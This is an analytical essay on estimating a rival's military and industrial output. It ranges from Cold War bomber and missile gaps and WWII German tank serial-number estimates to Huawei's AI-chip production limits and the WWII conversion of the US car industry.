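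American analysts had good evidence that the Soviet missile tests were real, but almost none on how many missiles the Soviet Union was making. They therefore assumed that it would turn a working missile into a large force as fast as it could. According to Eisenhower, the 1958 estimate was that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs in 1962 and possibly in 1961. The CIA's *Closing the Missile Gap* (1975) cites an internal paper of June 1959 titled "Soviet ICBM Production Under Certain Assumptions".

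In April 1960 the CIA (1960) reviewed the evidence again. Analysts knew which establishment near Moscow developed the missiles and probably built the prototypes, but they could not identify a factory producing them in series, and they found no direct evidence of the programme's size or pace. They judged the available information generally consistent with the estimated start date for series production, but so little information would have been consistent with many other dates.

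By 1962 the Soviet Union had 36 ICBM launchers. Comparing that with the forecast of 500 is a little unfair, because a launcher can have more than one missile and the forecasters had said "could". Still, the force was far smaller than American politicians had feared. The first Soviet ICBM was enormous, and crews could not store its very cold fuel on board, so the Soviet Union set up only four launchers for it and waited for the next model.

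Photographs from the first spy satellites corrected the forecast. By September 1961 American analysts had good coverage of more than half the areas where they thought Soviet ICBMs were most likely to be, and had found five confirmed or possible launch complexes. That spring Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet officer working for Western intelligence, had told them that Khrushchev's claims were a bluff, meant to make Western planners assume the Kremlin already had great military strength.

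The two gaps are strong evidence that analysts can overrate a rival, but they are not independent. They concern the same rival in the same decade, and many of the same agencies made the forecasts with the same shortage of information.

### Counting German tanks

The best evidence for measuring output comes from the Second World War, because the Allies later captured the German records and could check their estimates. *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II* (Ruggles and Brodie, 1947) describes how Allied analysts first estimated German production. Some projected prewar figures forward using British or American experience. Others multiplied the number of German units by the equipment each was supposed to have. Secret reports were so contradictory that an analyst could find support for any rate of output, and most relied on what seemed reasonable.

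In early 1943 economists at the American embassy in London began studying the markings on captured German equipment, starting with tyres and moving on to tanks. The simplest version of their method assumes that a factory numbers its tanks 1, 2, 3 and so on, and that its enemy is equally likely to capture any of them. If the enemy has captured N tanks and the highest serial number is M, the estimated total is:

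M + M/N − 1, or equivalently (N + 1)M/N − 1

The blog Just a Car Guy (2022) gives the example of five captured tanks numbered 21, 35, 42, 60 and 89. The factory must have made at least 89 tanks. The 84 unseen numbers below 89 fall into five gaps, one below each captured tank, with an average length of 16.8. The real total is probably about one average gap above the highest number, so the estimate is 89 plus 16.8, or about 106.

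An estimate from five tanks has a wide margin of error. If the factory had made 106 tanks, an estimate based on five random serial numbers would typically miss by about 18, and one based on ten would miss by about 9.

Real German tanks were harder to count. The authorities gave each manufacturer separate bands of serial numbers, and a new model always started a new block of 100, which left the end of the previous block unused. Analysts could see this in the sample, where 37 percent of the serial numbers on one type of tank fell in the first quarter of a block and only 18 percent in the last. They corrected for the unused numbers and checked the result against engine numbers. Gearbox numbers were easier to use because each type of tank had only one or two unbroken series, so analysts could update an estimate from one or two recently built tanks.

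Ruggles and Brodie compared the results for three months with the accepted estimate of August 1942 and the records of Speer's armaments ministry.

| Month | Accepted estimate of tanks made | Serial-number estimate | German records |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 1,000 | 169 | 122 |
| June 1941 | 1,550 | 244 | 271 |
| August 1942 | 1,550 | 327 | 342 |

The accepted figures were between four and a half and eight times too high. The serial-number estimates were 39 percent too high in the first month, 10 percent too low in the second and 4 percent too low in the third. Popular accounts often make the method sound more exact. Statistical Consultants Ltd, for example, gives an average of 246 tanks a month from June 1940 to September 1942 against a true figure of 245, but errors in different months partly cancel in an average.

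Ruggles and Brodie blamed the accepted estimates on a myth of German invincibility, which Nazi propagandists had built on the quick victories in Poland and France. The same myth helps explain why Allied analysts also underestimated Germany's reserves.

### What current output leaves out

The lesson for AI is to count what a rival's factories and data centres are producing for the task in question, and to be suspicious of any figure based on what they could produce. Treating all of SMIC's advanced lines as future sources of Ascend chips, for example, would repeat the reasoning of January 1957, when analysts' forecast of Bison bombers depended on other Soviet factories switching to make them.

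Counting output has its own problems, because a rival's most important activity may be one that nobody is sampling. Allied field teams neglected the markings on assault guns (guns mounted on tank chassis), and one collector was known as "Panther-happy", after the newest German tank. Analysts then underestimated assault-gun production by 71 percent in 1942 and 62 percent in 1943.

The line between output and potential output is also less clear than the lesson implies. Before the Normandy landings in 1944, the Western Allies had only two Panther tanks to examine. Each ran on 48 rubber-tyred wheels, and each tyre carried the number of the mould that made it. Analysts used the numbers to estimate how many moulds the German tyre companies had, and asked British manufacturers how many wheels a mould could produce. They estimated that Germany was making 270 Panthers a month in February 1944, assuming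 it was assembling tanks as fast as it could make wheels. The real figure was 276. The analysts had estimated capacity, and their figure was close to actual output because German factories were using nearly all their capacity.

The same approach failed for the V-1 flying bomb. Analysts used the serial numbers on its components to estimate that Germany had made 18,000 bombs in June and July 1944, but Germany had probably made no more than 6,000. The component makers were working at the estimated rate, but there was too little sheet metal to finish the bombs.

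The greatest weakness of a count is that it covers only the past. In August 1942, a perfect count of German tank production would have been 342 a month. Germany had not yet started making the Panther in quantity, and 18 months later it was making 276 a month of that model alone. The count of Soviet missiles was just as poor a guide to later numbers. Penkovskiy had warned that in two or three years there would be "a different picture", and by 1970 the Soviet Union had more ICBMs than the United States. An accurate low count can mislead anyone who projects it beyond a decision to expand production. This happened with German arms before 1942 and may have happened with the low American estimate of Huawei's output in 2025.

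Existing equipment is another difficulty for this view. While American analysts were arguing about heavy bombers, the Soviet Union had hundreds of Badgers, medium bombers best suited to targets in Europe and Asia. A Badger could not normally attack the United States and return, but with refuelling it could reach any American target on a one-way mission. In the attack that CIA analysts and their colleagues imagined for 1960, about 535 of the 1,150 aircraft were Badgers on such missions. Soviet leaders did not need a new factory for this, but they had to be willing to lose the aircraft. Chips that already run shopping or video services are more like the Badgers than like the unbuilt Bisons, because their owner can reassign them without manufacturing anything. The bomber gap is therefore better evidence against counting factory lines that might switch than against counting chips that already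 exist.

Some planners would accept all the evidence from the 1950s and still prefer a high forecast, because underestimating an enemy can lose a war, while overestimating it usually wastes money. If being one bomber short does three times as much harm as having one too many, the planner does best to prepare for a force so large that the rival has only a one in four chance of exceeding it. In general, if each unit of shortage does harm S and each unit of excess does harm E, the best level to prepare for is the one that the rival has a probability of S/(S + E) of staying below.

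Overestimating Soviet air power cost money. Time reported that in 1955 the Air Force sped up its B-52 bomber production schedules by 35 percent after weeks of conflicting reports about Russian air power. The next year Charles Wilson, the defence secretary, raised the production goal from 17 to 20 a month. In 1957, according to Time's *Airplane Slowdown*, Wilson cut it to 15 and said that American intelligence had overrated Soviet production.

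The planner's argument justifies preparing for more than the most likely outcome, but not raising the forecast itself, because a planner who receives a padded figure may add a second margin without knowing about the first. Analysts can avoid this by giving both the possible and the probable number, as they did in 1958 when they wrote that the Soviet Union could have 500 or 600 heavy bombers and tankers by 1963 but would probably have 200 or 300.

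## The case for following the scarcest input, and its test in chip factories

The V-1 estimate of 1944 was three times too high because analysts counted components without accounting for Germany's shortage of sheet metal. A forecaster who follows the scarcest input tries to avoid that mistake by listing everything a weapon or chip needs, finding what the rival has least of relative to the need, and treating that as the limit on output. On this view, even if the rival is able and willing to convert a civilian plant, the conversion changes the forecast only if the plant supplies that input.

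### A formula for the limit

Suppose each finished unit needs a fixed amount r of every input, and the rival has an amount a of each input available during the period. With n inputs, the most it can produce is:

Q = min(a₁/r₁, a₂/r₂, …, aₙ/rₙ)

Economists call this a Leontief production function, after Wassily Leontief, who modelled whole economies using fixed proportions of inputs. Each ratio is the number of units that one input would allow if the others were unlimited. The smallest ratio sets output, and adding more of any other input does not increase it.

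Huawei's Ascend 910C, its best AI chip in 2025, needs two logic dies and eight stacks of HBM. Suppose Huawei has 4 million working dies and 2 million stacks for the year. It has enough dies for 2 million chips, but the stacks limit it to 250,000. If a phone-chip line switched to Ascend dies and added another 2 million dies, Huawei would still make 250,000 chips. Another 2 million stacks would double its output. Two million stacks is a realistic figure, since SemiAnalysis expected CXMT to make that many in 2026.

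The formula also shows how much easing one shortage can raise output before another input becomes the limit. SemiAnalysis estimated that if Huawei could have paired every logic die with HBM, it would have made more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 instead of about 300,000. Between those two output levels, an extra memory plant raises output, but an extra phone-chip line doesn't.

The formula's weakness is that a rival can change both a and r. It can add to a from stocks. If it uses u units of an input each month and makes or buys p, a stock of S lasts S/(u − p) months, and the input isn't scarce during those months. Engineers can also lower r by changing the design. The formula also covers only one design. If a company sells several designs that draw on different inputs, the forecaster has to find the mix with the largest total that stays within every input's limit.

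### Ball bearings and fuel

Allied planners reasoned this way in June 1943, when they made the German ball-bearing industry a target for American bombers. Aircraft, tanks and machine tools need bearings, and the United States Strategic Bombing Survey later agreed that German war production could not have done without them. Yet the damage to the bearing plants at Schweinfurt did not measurably reduce essential production.

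The planners were right that bearings were indispensable, but they assumed that equipment designs were fixed and gave too little weight to Germany's spare bearings. German engineers redesigned equipment to take other types. American losses were also too heavy to repeat the raids quickly. On 14 October 1943 the Americans sent 228 bombers to Schweinfurt, lost 62 and brought 138 back damaged. For about four months afterwards they did not fly deep into Germany without fighter escort, and German managers used the time to repair machines and move some production elsewhere.

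Fuel was different. Conquest had eased most of Germany's shortages of raw materials, but the United States Strategic Bombing Survey named oil and rubber as exceptions. Germany was already using the main substitute for crude oil, which was fuel made from coal. The synthetic plants that made it supplied nearly all of Germany's aviation fuel. They were making about 316,000 tons of fuel a month when American bombers began attacking them in May 1944, but made 107,000 tons in June and 17,000 in September. Their output of aviation fuel fell from 175,000 tons in April to 5,000 in September.

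That September, German factories were building about three times as many single-engine fighters as they had before the February raids. But Germany could not train enough pilots or keep the aircraft flying, so converting more civilian factories to aircraft production would have added nothing to its strength in the air, as the formula implies.

The two cases differed in how long Germany could cover a shortfall. Both inputs were indispensable, so a forecaster could not have told the cases apart by need alone. Germany had enough bearings to last until the repairs were done. It had little fuel in store, and although it put as many as 350,000 people to work repairing the synthetic plants and building new ones, the bombers kept coming back.

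### Phone chips and AI chips on the same lines

Chinese AI chips offer a more recent test, because several forecasters published numbers for Huawei and analysts have since estimated what the company made.

SMIC makes Huawei's Ascend AI dies and the Kirin processors in Huawei's phones with the same family of 7-nanometre-class processes. The machines on such a line print whatever pattern is on the mask, the plate that carries a chip's design, so SMIC can switch a line from one product to the other without buying a new set of machines. Every wafer it uses for phone processors is one it can't use for AI chips. Export controls on chipmaking equipment make it harder to add lines, though SemiAnalysis expected SMIC's advanced capacity to grow from 45,000 wafer starts a month at the end of 2025 to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027.

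The two products have different yields because defects fall more or less evenly across a wafer, so a large die is more likely to contain one. In the simplest model, the yield, or share of dies that work, is e^(−DA), where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the area of the die. Epoch AI illustrates the effect by assuming that 70 percent of Kirin 9020 dies work, which implies a D of about 0.0026. The table applies the same D to the dies in Huawei's AI chips.

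| Die | Area (mm²) | Share that work |
|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9020 phone processor | 137 | 70% (assumed) |
| Ascend 950 logic die | about 400 | 35% |
| Ascend 910C logic die | about 665 | 18% |
| Very large AI die | 800 | 12% |

A wafer also holds fewer large dies. Epoch AI calculates that, with both effects combined, the same line would produce about 30 times as many working Kirin processors as 800-square-millimetre AI dies. The true yields are secret, but *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cited reports that fewer than half of SMIC's 7-nanometre chips worked, compared with 90 percent at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips.

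Poor yields are one reason SMIC gave Ascend only a small part of its advanced capacity in 2025, as small phone processors made better business sense. SemiAnalysis thought this allocation could change quickly and that a switch would hurt Chinese consumers little, because the phone makers Oppo and Xiaomi get their processors from TSMC. If Huawei made fewer phones, its rivals could make more without using any of SMIC's lines.

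SemiAnalysis allowed for 20,000 Ascend wafer starts a month, which its report says would yield millions of dies a month. It probably meant millions a year, because a standard 300-millimetre wafer has room for only about 80 dies of the 910C's size, so 20,000 wafers would give at most 1.6 million dies a month even if every die worked. If SMIC put all its advanced lines on Ascend, it could make tens of millions of dies a year.

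Huawei has needed much less than that. Its main chip for 2026, the Ascend 950, uses two of the smaller dies in the table. If those yields are right and a fifth of the finished packages fail, the million or so 950s that Epoch AI expects this year need about 4,500 wafers a month, a tenth of SMIC's advanced capacity at the end of 2025. Even if only a third as many dies worked, Huawei would need fewer than 14,000 wafers a month. Huawei had nothing to gain from converting phone-chip lines, even though they were easy to convert.

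### Why memory sets the limit

SemiAnalysis concluded in September 2025 that HBM was the constraint on Ascend production. Chinese negotiators seemed to agree, since in trade talks they asked Washington to relax its controls on HBM but did not ask for lithography tools or more access to TSMC. Negotiators sometimes ask for what they expect to get, but a rival's requests are still useful evidence of what it lacks.

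The Chinese memory maker CXMT was starting more than 250,000 wafers of ordinary memory a month. SemiAnalysis calculated that less than half of CXMT's capacity would be enough for tens of millions of HBM stacks, but it forecast only 2 million for 2026 because CXMT had not yet installed the tools to convert its ordinary memory lines to HBM.

The layers of an HBM stack are memory dies, so much of the work on the wafer stays the same. The difficult steps interrupt that work or follow it. The manufacturer etches vertical holes through each die and fills them with copper to carry power and signals between layers. It then grinds the wafers down to a few hundredths of a millimetre, cuts out the dies and bonds eight or more of them on top of one another. Each added layer raises the chance of a fault in the stack. If each layer has a 95 percent chance of being added without a fault, 66 percent of eight-layer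 stacks will be free of faults. At 99 percent per layer the figure is 92 percent, so a maker with a little more experience gets about 40 percent more memory from the same wafers.

Export controls block only part of this work. Epoch AI lists the tools for a newer method of stacking chips that shares several steps with HBM. Controls cover the machines that fill the holes with copper. They stop the American company Lam Research, but not Japan's Tokyo Electron, from selling the etching machines. Tools for cutting, aligning and inspecting are uncontrolled, and grinding tools are nearly so. SemiAnalysis reported that CXMT, expecting sanctions, had stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024, and that older bonding machines would be slower but add little to the cost. Chinese packaging companies were also building capacity to do the stacking for CXMT. CXMT could therefore make the switch, but it was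 unclear how fast.

Epoch AI assumes that a wafer takes five months to go from the start of production to a finished AI chip. For CXMT's HBM production, it uses SemiAnalysis figures, which rise from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. CXMT reaches 30,000 a month only in December 2026, and wafers it starts after July don't become chips until 2027. If the rise is steady, it is still starting fewer than 20,000 a month in July. Multiplying 30,000 by twelve, which gives 360,000 wafers, therefore overstates the supply for 2026 chips. Accounting for both the gradual increase and the five-month delay cuts Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output from Chinese HBM to a quarter of what it would otherwise be.

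A forecaster can easily make this error with any converted plant, because announcements usually give the capacity at the end of the ramp-up. A line that reaches full speed in December contributes very little to that year's output.

### The forecasts for 2025

In June 2025 the US Commerce Department said China would make 200,000 AI chips that year. People familiar with Huawei's plans spoke of 300,000 to 400,000. In December, *China's AI Chip Deficit*, by McGuire at the Council on Foreign Relations, used 400,000 as its middle case and treated 800,000 as a very aggressive one. But SemiAnalysis had already estimated 805,000 in September, and Epoch AI now estimates 800,000 for the year.

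McGuire credits SemiAnalysis with an estimate of only 200,000 to 300,000 for 2025. The September report gives almost the same range, 250,000 to 300,000, for the chips Huawei could make from CXMT's memory in 2026, so the 2026 estimate may have been misdated. Whatever the reason, McGuire meant the analysis to be generous to Huawei but left out the highest public estimate of its output.

Nobody outside the company has its production records. Epoch AI takes some of its inputs from SemiAnalysis, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. But shipments point in the same direction. The market research firm IDC counted more than 300,000 Huawei accelerators shipped in the first half of 2025, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). If that is right, Huawei had passed the Commerce Department's full-year figure by about the time the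 department gave it.

Stocks account for most of the gap. Export controls barred TSMC from making advanced AI chips for Huawei, but by SemiAnalysis's count Huawei still got more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC through orders placed by another company, Sophgo. Blablová and Rahman gave a lower figure of over 2 million. Either number would have been enough for a year or more of production while SMIC was still learning to make the dies itself.

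Chinese firms obtained memory in the same way. The American government announced its controls on high-bandwidth memory on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance from the end of that month. Between those dates, Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China. Other purchases brought Chinese firms' total to about 13 million stacks, which SemiAnalysis estimated was enough for 1.6 million 910C chips.

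The Commerce Department may have meant to count only what Chinese factories could produce unaided, which would make its figure easier to defend. But a teardown of the 910C found logic dies from TSMC and memory from the Korean makers Samsung and SK Hynix, so a policymaker who wanted to know how many AI chips Huawei would have in 2025 also needed to count stocks of such parts.

### The forecasts for 2026

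SemiAnalysis did count Huawei's stocks of foreign HBM and expected them to run out by the end of 2025. It predicted that, without more, Huawei would be unable to make even 1 million Ascend chips in 2026, leaving Nvidia and AMD with effectively no competition in China. Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million this year, which the Wall Street Journal reports is also Huawei's own forecast. The table divides these chips by the source of their memory. Its last two columns are calculated from the specifications that Epoch AI and Blablová and Rahman give for each chip.

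| Chip and memory | Units | H100-equivalents | Share of total memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR, slower non-HBM memory | 750,000 | about 380,000 | 31% |
| Ascend 910C, HBM stockpiled or smuggled by 2025 | 430,000 | about 340,000 | 36% |
| Ascend 950DT, Chinese HBM | 240,000 | about 120,000 | 25% |
| Ascend 950DT, HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | about 40,000 | 8% |
| Total | 1,500,000 | 880,000 | 100% |

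The forecast was more accurate than it appears from the headline numbers, because it was conditional. Without the chips that use foreign HBM, 990,000 remain. The estimate for Chinese memory also looks sound, since 240,000 chips is close to the 250,000 to 300,000 that SemiAnalysis had expected from CXMT.

Even 240,000 may be too many. In late November, Downing wrote in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (2026) that no Chinese company yet had HBM in volume and that Huawei had not named the source of the HBM it was shipping.

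The stockpile lasted longer than expected. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80 percent of the 13 million stacks and had used about 7.6 million of them by the end of 2025. That leaves 2.8 million, enough for 280,000 finished chips after packaging failures. Memory smuggled during 2025 adds another 150,000 chips, because it let Huawei save some of its stock. The smuggling estimate is very rough. Epoch AI looked at two distributors of Samsung products that analysts suspect of smuggling, treated their revenue above the normal level as payment for smuggled HBM at $15 a gigabyte, and assumed that 80 percent of that memory went to Huawei.

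SemiAnalysis missed the half of the 1.5 million chips that have no HBM. It had considered whether China would use slower memory, but dismissed that option as unsuitable for leading language models and large-scale inference. Ten days after SemiAnalysis published, Huawei announced a roadmap that included the 950PR, the version of the Ascend 950 for the prefill stage of inference. The chip was in mass production by the first quarter of 2026. Its memory appears to be close to LPDDR, the low-power kind found in phones and laptops, which CXMT was already making in large quantities. A purported photograph of the chip supports this, because the memory modules sit too far from the logic dies to be HBM.

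This was an unusual conversion of civilian capacity. CXMT's ordinary memory lines became part of China's AI supply without needing new tools, five-month ramps or good stacking yields, because Huawei changed its chip to accept the memory they already made. A forecaster who asked only how soon CXMT could turn those lines into HBM lines would have missed it. Conversion can happen in product design as well as in the factory, and the lag then depends on the designers, who may have started long before outsiders hear of it.

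Epoch AI's figure is still a forecast, since the year has a few weeks left. By IDC's count, Huawei shipped 572,000 accelerators in the first half of 2026. To reach 1.5 million, it would have to ship about 930,000 in the second half, over 60 percent more. That is possible because the 950DT was not due until the last quarter, but a total somewhat below 1.5 million would not be surprising.

The results suggest that forecasts based on the scarcest input will tend to be too low. Under the formula, only an increase in the scarcest input raises output, and it does so substantially, so a competent rival puts its engineers, buyers and smugglers to work on getting more of it. The Chinese state's main chip fund invested $2 billion in CXMT. The longer the forecast period, the more time such efforts have to succeed.

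A determined opponent can keep the limit in place, as the Allies did with fuel. American controls on memory were looser. Samsung had a month to ship, and as of September 2025 CXMT itself was not on the American government's list of restricted companies.

### More chips, but weaker ones

The redesign raised the number of chips much more than their combined performance. The 950PR has half the memory bandwidth of the older 910C and about two thirds of its arithmetic speed on paper. In the table, it makes up half of all units but 43 percent of the H100-equivalents and less than a third of the memory bandwidth. SemiAnalysis's mix of chips for 2025 puts that year's output at roughly 570,000 H100-equivalents. From 2025 to 2026, the number of chips nearly doubles while computing power rises by about half.

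Smaller dies are partly responsible. Huawei went from two dies of about 665 square millimetres in the 910C to two of about 400 in the 950, probably because a larger share of small dies work. At the yields in the earlier table, a wafer cut into the smaller dies gives about twice as much working silicon. McGuire saw from the roadmap that Huawei's 2026 chips would be less powerful than its 2025 chip and took this as a sign that Chinese factories were struggling. That was a reasonable inference about the quality of each chip but a poor guide to how many Huawei would make.

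The 950PR's slower memory matters little for prefill but would make it a poor choice for decode. An operator can get good use from both chips by running prefill on 950PRs and decode on 950DTs, provided it has enough of each. With 750,000 950PRs to 320,000 950DTs, there may be too few 950DTs, in which case the scarcity of HBM limits the service even though Huawei has made plenty of chips.

Huawei's position relative to Nvidia hardly changed. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's output is under 4 percent of that, or 6 percent at the upper end of the uncertainty range. McGuire's aggressive case had come to about the same share. Forecasters whose estimates of Huawei's production differed several-fold would all have been right that it would not rival Nvidia's.

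For some questions that is all a government needs to know. For others, such as how many people Chinese companies can serve with AI or how many chips they could devote to a military project, the absolute number matters and Nvidia's output is irrelevant. Anyone who forecast these using the figure of 200,000 for 2025 would have been wrong by a factor of four.

### Where the limit goes next

Memory was still scarce at the end of 2026. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that in September Huawei brought forward the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by three quarters and admitted that supply could not keep up. In early December it asked prospective buyers of a version called the 960DT to bring their own high-bandwidth memory (HBM), according to *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM* (Peddie, 2026). Huawei got past the shortage for one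 kind of chip by using ordinary memory, but not for the kind that has to be fast.

Huawei is also trying to design its own HBM. In February 2027 its researchers are due to present a version with a 4,096-bit interface, twice as wide as that of HBM4, the current standard. They make it by bonding five whole wafers into a stack. This avoids handling thousands of separate dies, but the manufacturer can't discard faulty dies before bonding, so some good dies end up bonded to bad ones. If 90 percent of the dies on each wafer work, only 59 percent of the five-layer stacks will work, even before counting bonding faults. A conference paper can show that the design is feasible without showing that a factory can make it in volume.

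Huawei will probably have used up the foreign stockpile by then. The 910Cs that make up nearly a third of this year's units depend on that stockpile and on earlier smuggling. For 2027, the only obvious replacement of the same size is CXMT's growing output, which Huawei has to share. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM will fall from 75 percent in 2026 to 65 percent in 2028 as Cambricon, Alibaba and other Chinese chip designers compete for it.

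Later in the decade, logic could again become the limit. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Chinese makers can supply to Huawei, but will have only 11 times as much by 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from 2.7 times to 9. Huawei could respond by putting more logic and less memory in each chip, but it would then need many more wafers from SMIC, whose output could become the scarcest input. In that case, phone-chip lines that added nothing to an Ascend forecast for 2026 would be worth counting, at the yield SMIC had reached by then.

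## How fast civilian plants have changed their product

SMIC can switch a phone-chip line to AI chips far sooner than CXMT can switch its memory lines to HBM. The lag depends mostly on how much of a plant's equipment suits the new product. The American car industry left an unusually full record of a large switch. Its companies stopped making cars in early 1942 and had almost all their capacity on arms work by July. The interval of about six months understates the lag, because the companies had begun preparing more than a year earlier and much of the arms work went into new buildings.

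### Reuther's 500 planes a day

In December 1940, a year before the United States entered the war, Walter Reuther of the United Automobile Workers, a toolmaker by trade, proposed making 500 fighter planes a day on idle machines in Detroit's car plants. As Clark (1942) explained in *The Strange Story of the Reuther Plan*, union members surveyed idle machines in the plants of rival companies, which no single company could have done. Under the plan, the industry would skip its 1942 models, freeing 12,000 to 15,000 skilled mechanics to make new dies and fixtures. These tools, which shape metal or hold it in place, would let existing machines produce aircraft parts. Reuther expected the first planes within six months.

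Reuther's figure of 500 aircraft a day was unrealistic. It comes to over 150,000 a year even with Sundays off, while the whole country built about 96,000 in 1944, its best year, according to Gropman (1996) in *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II*. Clark thought Reuther had picked the figure to attract attention, since Detroit lacked some of the machine tools and skills that aircraft required.

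William Knudsen, a former president of General Motors who was running the government's production office, met Reuther in March 1941. They largely agreed about wings and fuselages, but Knudsen insisted that very few of the industry's plants could make parts for aircraft engines. Reuther offered to check a plant machine by machine. The check never happened, and ten months later Reuther was still waiting to see a set of engine drawings.

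A year after that meeting, Charles Wilson, the new president of General Motors and later the defence secretary who cut B-52 production, debated Reuther in front of the press. According to the transcript, *Debate; Reuther Plan* (1942), Wilson said that few of the company's large presses were suitable for aircraft either. He also complained that the plan didn't specify the plane's size or its engine's type and power, when the armed services wanted between 35 and 40 kinds of combat aircraft.

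Estimates of how much of the industry could convert varied widely. In December 1940 the companies said 10 or 15 percent. By October 1941, with cuts to car production on the way, the engineer Alex Taub testified that the companies freely admitted to 50 percent, and perhaps 70 in some areas. Reuther claimed 85 percent of the machinery could convert. Clark thought the argument was empty until somebody answered the question "Convertible to what?" If the Army had wanted millions of trucks, nearly every machine would have been useful, but far fewer could have made machine guns.

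The companies also had an interest in giving a low estimate. A Senate committee noted that they changed their minds about their factories only after the government had made it impossible to keep building cars. *Arsenal in Transition* (Wanek, 2026) found no direct evidence that they deliberately misled anyone. Even so, forecasters should expect low estimates from owners who would rather not switch and high ones from promoters like Reuther.

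### Ninety-three operations against twenty-five

*Conversion for War* (Geschelin, 1942) compared the Allison aircraft engine with a Cadillac car engine, part by part. An operation here is one machining step, such as drilling a hole or grinding a surface.

| Part | Allison aircraft engine | Cadillac car engine |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting rod | 93 operations | 25 operations |
| Crankshaft | 80 operations | 62 operations |
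| Cylinder block | 17 pieces | 1 piece |

If every operation took the same time and the same machines could do them all, a shop that made 100 Cadillac rods a day could make 27 Allison rods, and a shop that made 100 Cadillac crankshafts could make 78 Allison crankshafts. An engine needs both parts, so the rod shop would limit engine output, and much of the crankshaft shop's capacity would sit idle unless the company found more machines for rods. The real loss of output was probably greater, because aircraft engines also needed much finer tolerances. When Ford began building Pratt & Whitney engines in 1941, in a plant made for the purpose, its first test runs showed how hard it was for car makers to meet those tolerances.

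Small manufacturers often had less to change. The War Production Board's *Converting Industry* (1942) records a February 1942 conference at which a speaker listed factories that had already switched. A maker of orange squeezers was producing gauges, a hair-curler plant was making clamps for aircraft factories, and a fishnet mill was weaving camouflage nets. In each case the new product was small and required much the same kind of work as the old one.

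General-purpose machines also make it faster to change products. A General Motors publicity caption, in the Detroit Public Library's *Workers operating radial drill at Fisher Body Division plant* (1942), describes a large drill that finished a diesel crankcase and began work on a gun housing 19 minutes later, after workers changed the cutting tool, the settings and the fixture. Company publicists would pick a fast example, and the drill was moving from one arms job to another, but the principle still holds, as it does for SMIC's lines. By contrast, a press that can stamp only the roof of one car model needs new dies before it can make anything else, and sometimes new dies are not enough.

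### The order to stop making cars

Clark reports that car production in 1941, while Reuther and Knudsen were arguing, was the second highest ever. In April Knudsen persuaded the companies to cut output by about a fifth from August. A competing agency demanded a 50 percent cut, and after a long dispute the government settled on about 43 percent. Officials feared that a deeper cut would put people out of work before there were jobs for them on arms contracts.

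The attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941 ended the dispute. At its first meeting, in January 1942, the new War Production Board barred the companies from building passenger cars once they had filled that month's quotas, and the last ones came off the lines in February. The industry's defence work grew by 46 percent in the next two months. By July, according to Wanek's figures, 95.1 percent of the industry was working on defence. That figure measures what the companies were working on and is a poor guide to how many weapons they were finishing.

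In October 1941 car companies planned to do 62 percent of their defence work in new factories that the government paid for and 38 percent in converted ones. They mostly made trucks, jeeps and components in converted plants, and tanks and complete aircraft in new ones. Two new plants, Chrysler's Detroit Tank Arsenal and a Fisher Body factory, built 35,371 tanks, three quarters of the car companies' wartime total.

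The October figures probably understate the eventual role of converted plants, because ending car production emptied so much floor space. In late 1944 Chrysler's president said the company would have to clear 17 million square feet before it could build a car, according to Time's *AUTOS*. War work had evidently filled much of its old space.

Machine tools could be reused less reliably than factory floor space. Hudson's engineers refitted many car machines to make aircraft parts, according to a caption from the industry's wartime council at the Detroit Public Library, and Geschelin wrote of plants converting with virtually no new machine tools. But Ford had to design 8,128 new machine tools to make aircraft engines. Chrysler needed more than 7,000 for its engine plant in Chicago and still had only three quarters of them in late 1943. The Detroit Public Library's February 1942 photograph *Presses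 and tools in parking lot, Chevrolet plant, Flint, Michigan* shows car-making machinery left outdoors because the company had no time to find storage for it.

| Plants | Type | Decision or start | First output | Full production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detroit Tank Arsenal | New | September 1940 | Spring 1941 | Early 1942 |
| Willow Run bomber plant | New | Spring 1941 | Autumn 1942 | Spring 1944 |
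| Existing car plants | Converted | January 1942, with some work earlier | Within weeks where contracts were in place | About late 1943, when national arms output peaked |

The tank arsenal is evidence that converting a plant isn't always quicker than building one. Chrysler started on an empty site and had a finished factory seven months later. Conversion saves the time it takes to put up a building, but that helps only if the building would otherwise be the last thing finished. Suppose a new building takes nine months, new tools take twelve, and a company orders both on the same day. The company waits twelve months for the tools, and it would wait just as long if it used an empty car plant. To shorten the wait, it needs a plant whose tools also suit the new product.

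Those figures are close to the real ones. Wanek puts delivery times for machine tools at six to twelve months, and many companies lengthened the delay by not ordering tools until they had signed the main contract. The tools came mostly from about 200 small firms, which could not keep up with orders from every industry at once. A forecaster who relies on how long one factory would take to convert on its own will therefore underestimate how long a whole country would take, because all the converting factories need tools from the same suppliers.

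Ford's Willow Run plant, near Detroit, shows how long a difficult product can take even with ample money and space. Ford began work on the plant in spring 1941 to build the B-24, a four-engined bomber. The plant completed its first aircraft in autumn 1942 and fewer than 60 by the end of that year. By spring 1944 it was finishing more than 400 a month, roughly one an hour. Some of the delay came from the military, which made 372 changes to the initial design. These required 48,000 hours of engineering and 290,000 hours of retooling. Ford eventually limited the disruption by building a fixed number of aircraft to an outdated design while it prepared the line for the next version.

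### How output grew under pressure

A converted plant's output in its first month is a poor predictor of its output a year later. Economists have known since the 1930s that aircraft factories needed fewer hours of work per plane as they built more planes, an effect called learning by doing. But the government tended to give its biggest orders to the factories it expected to perform best, so the orders themselves may have done little to improve those factories.

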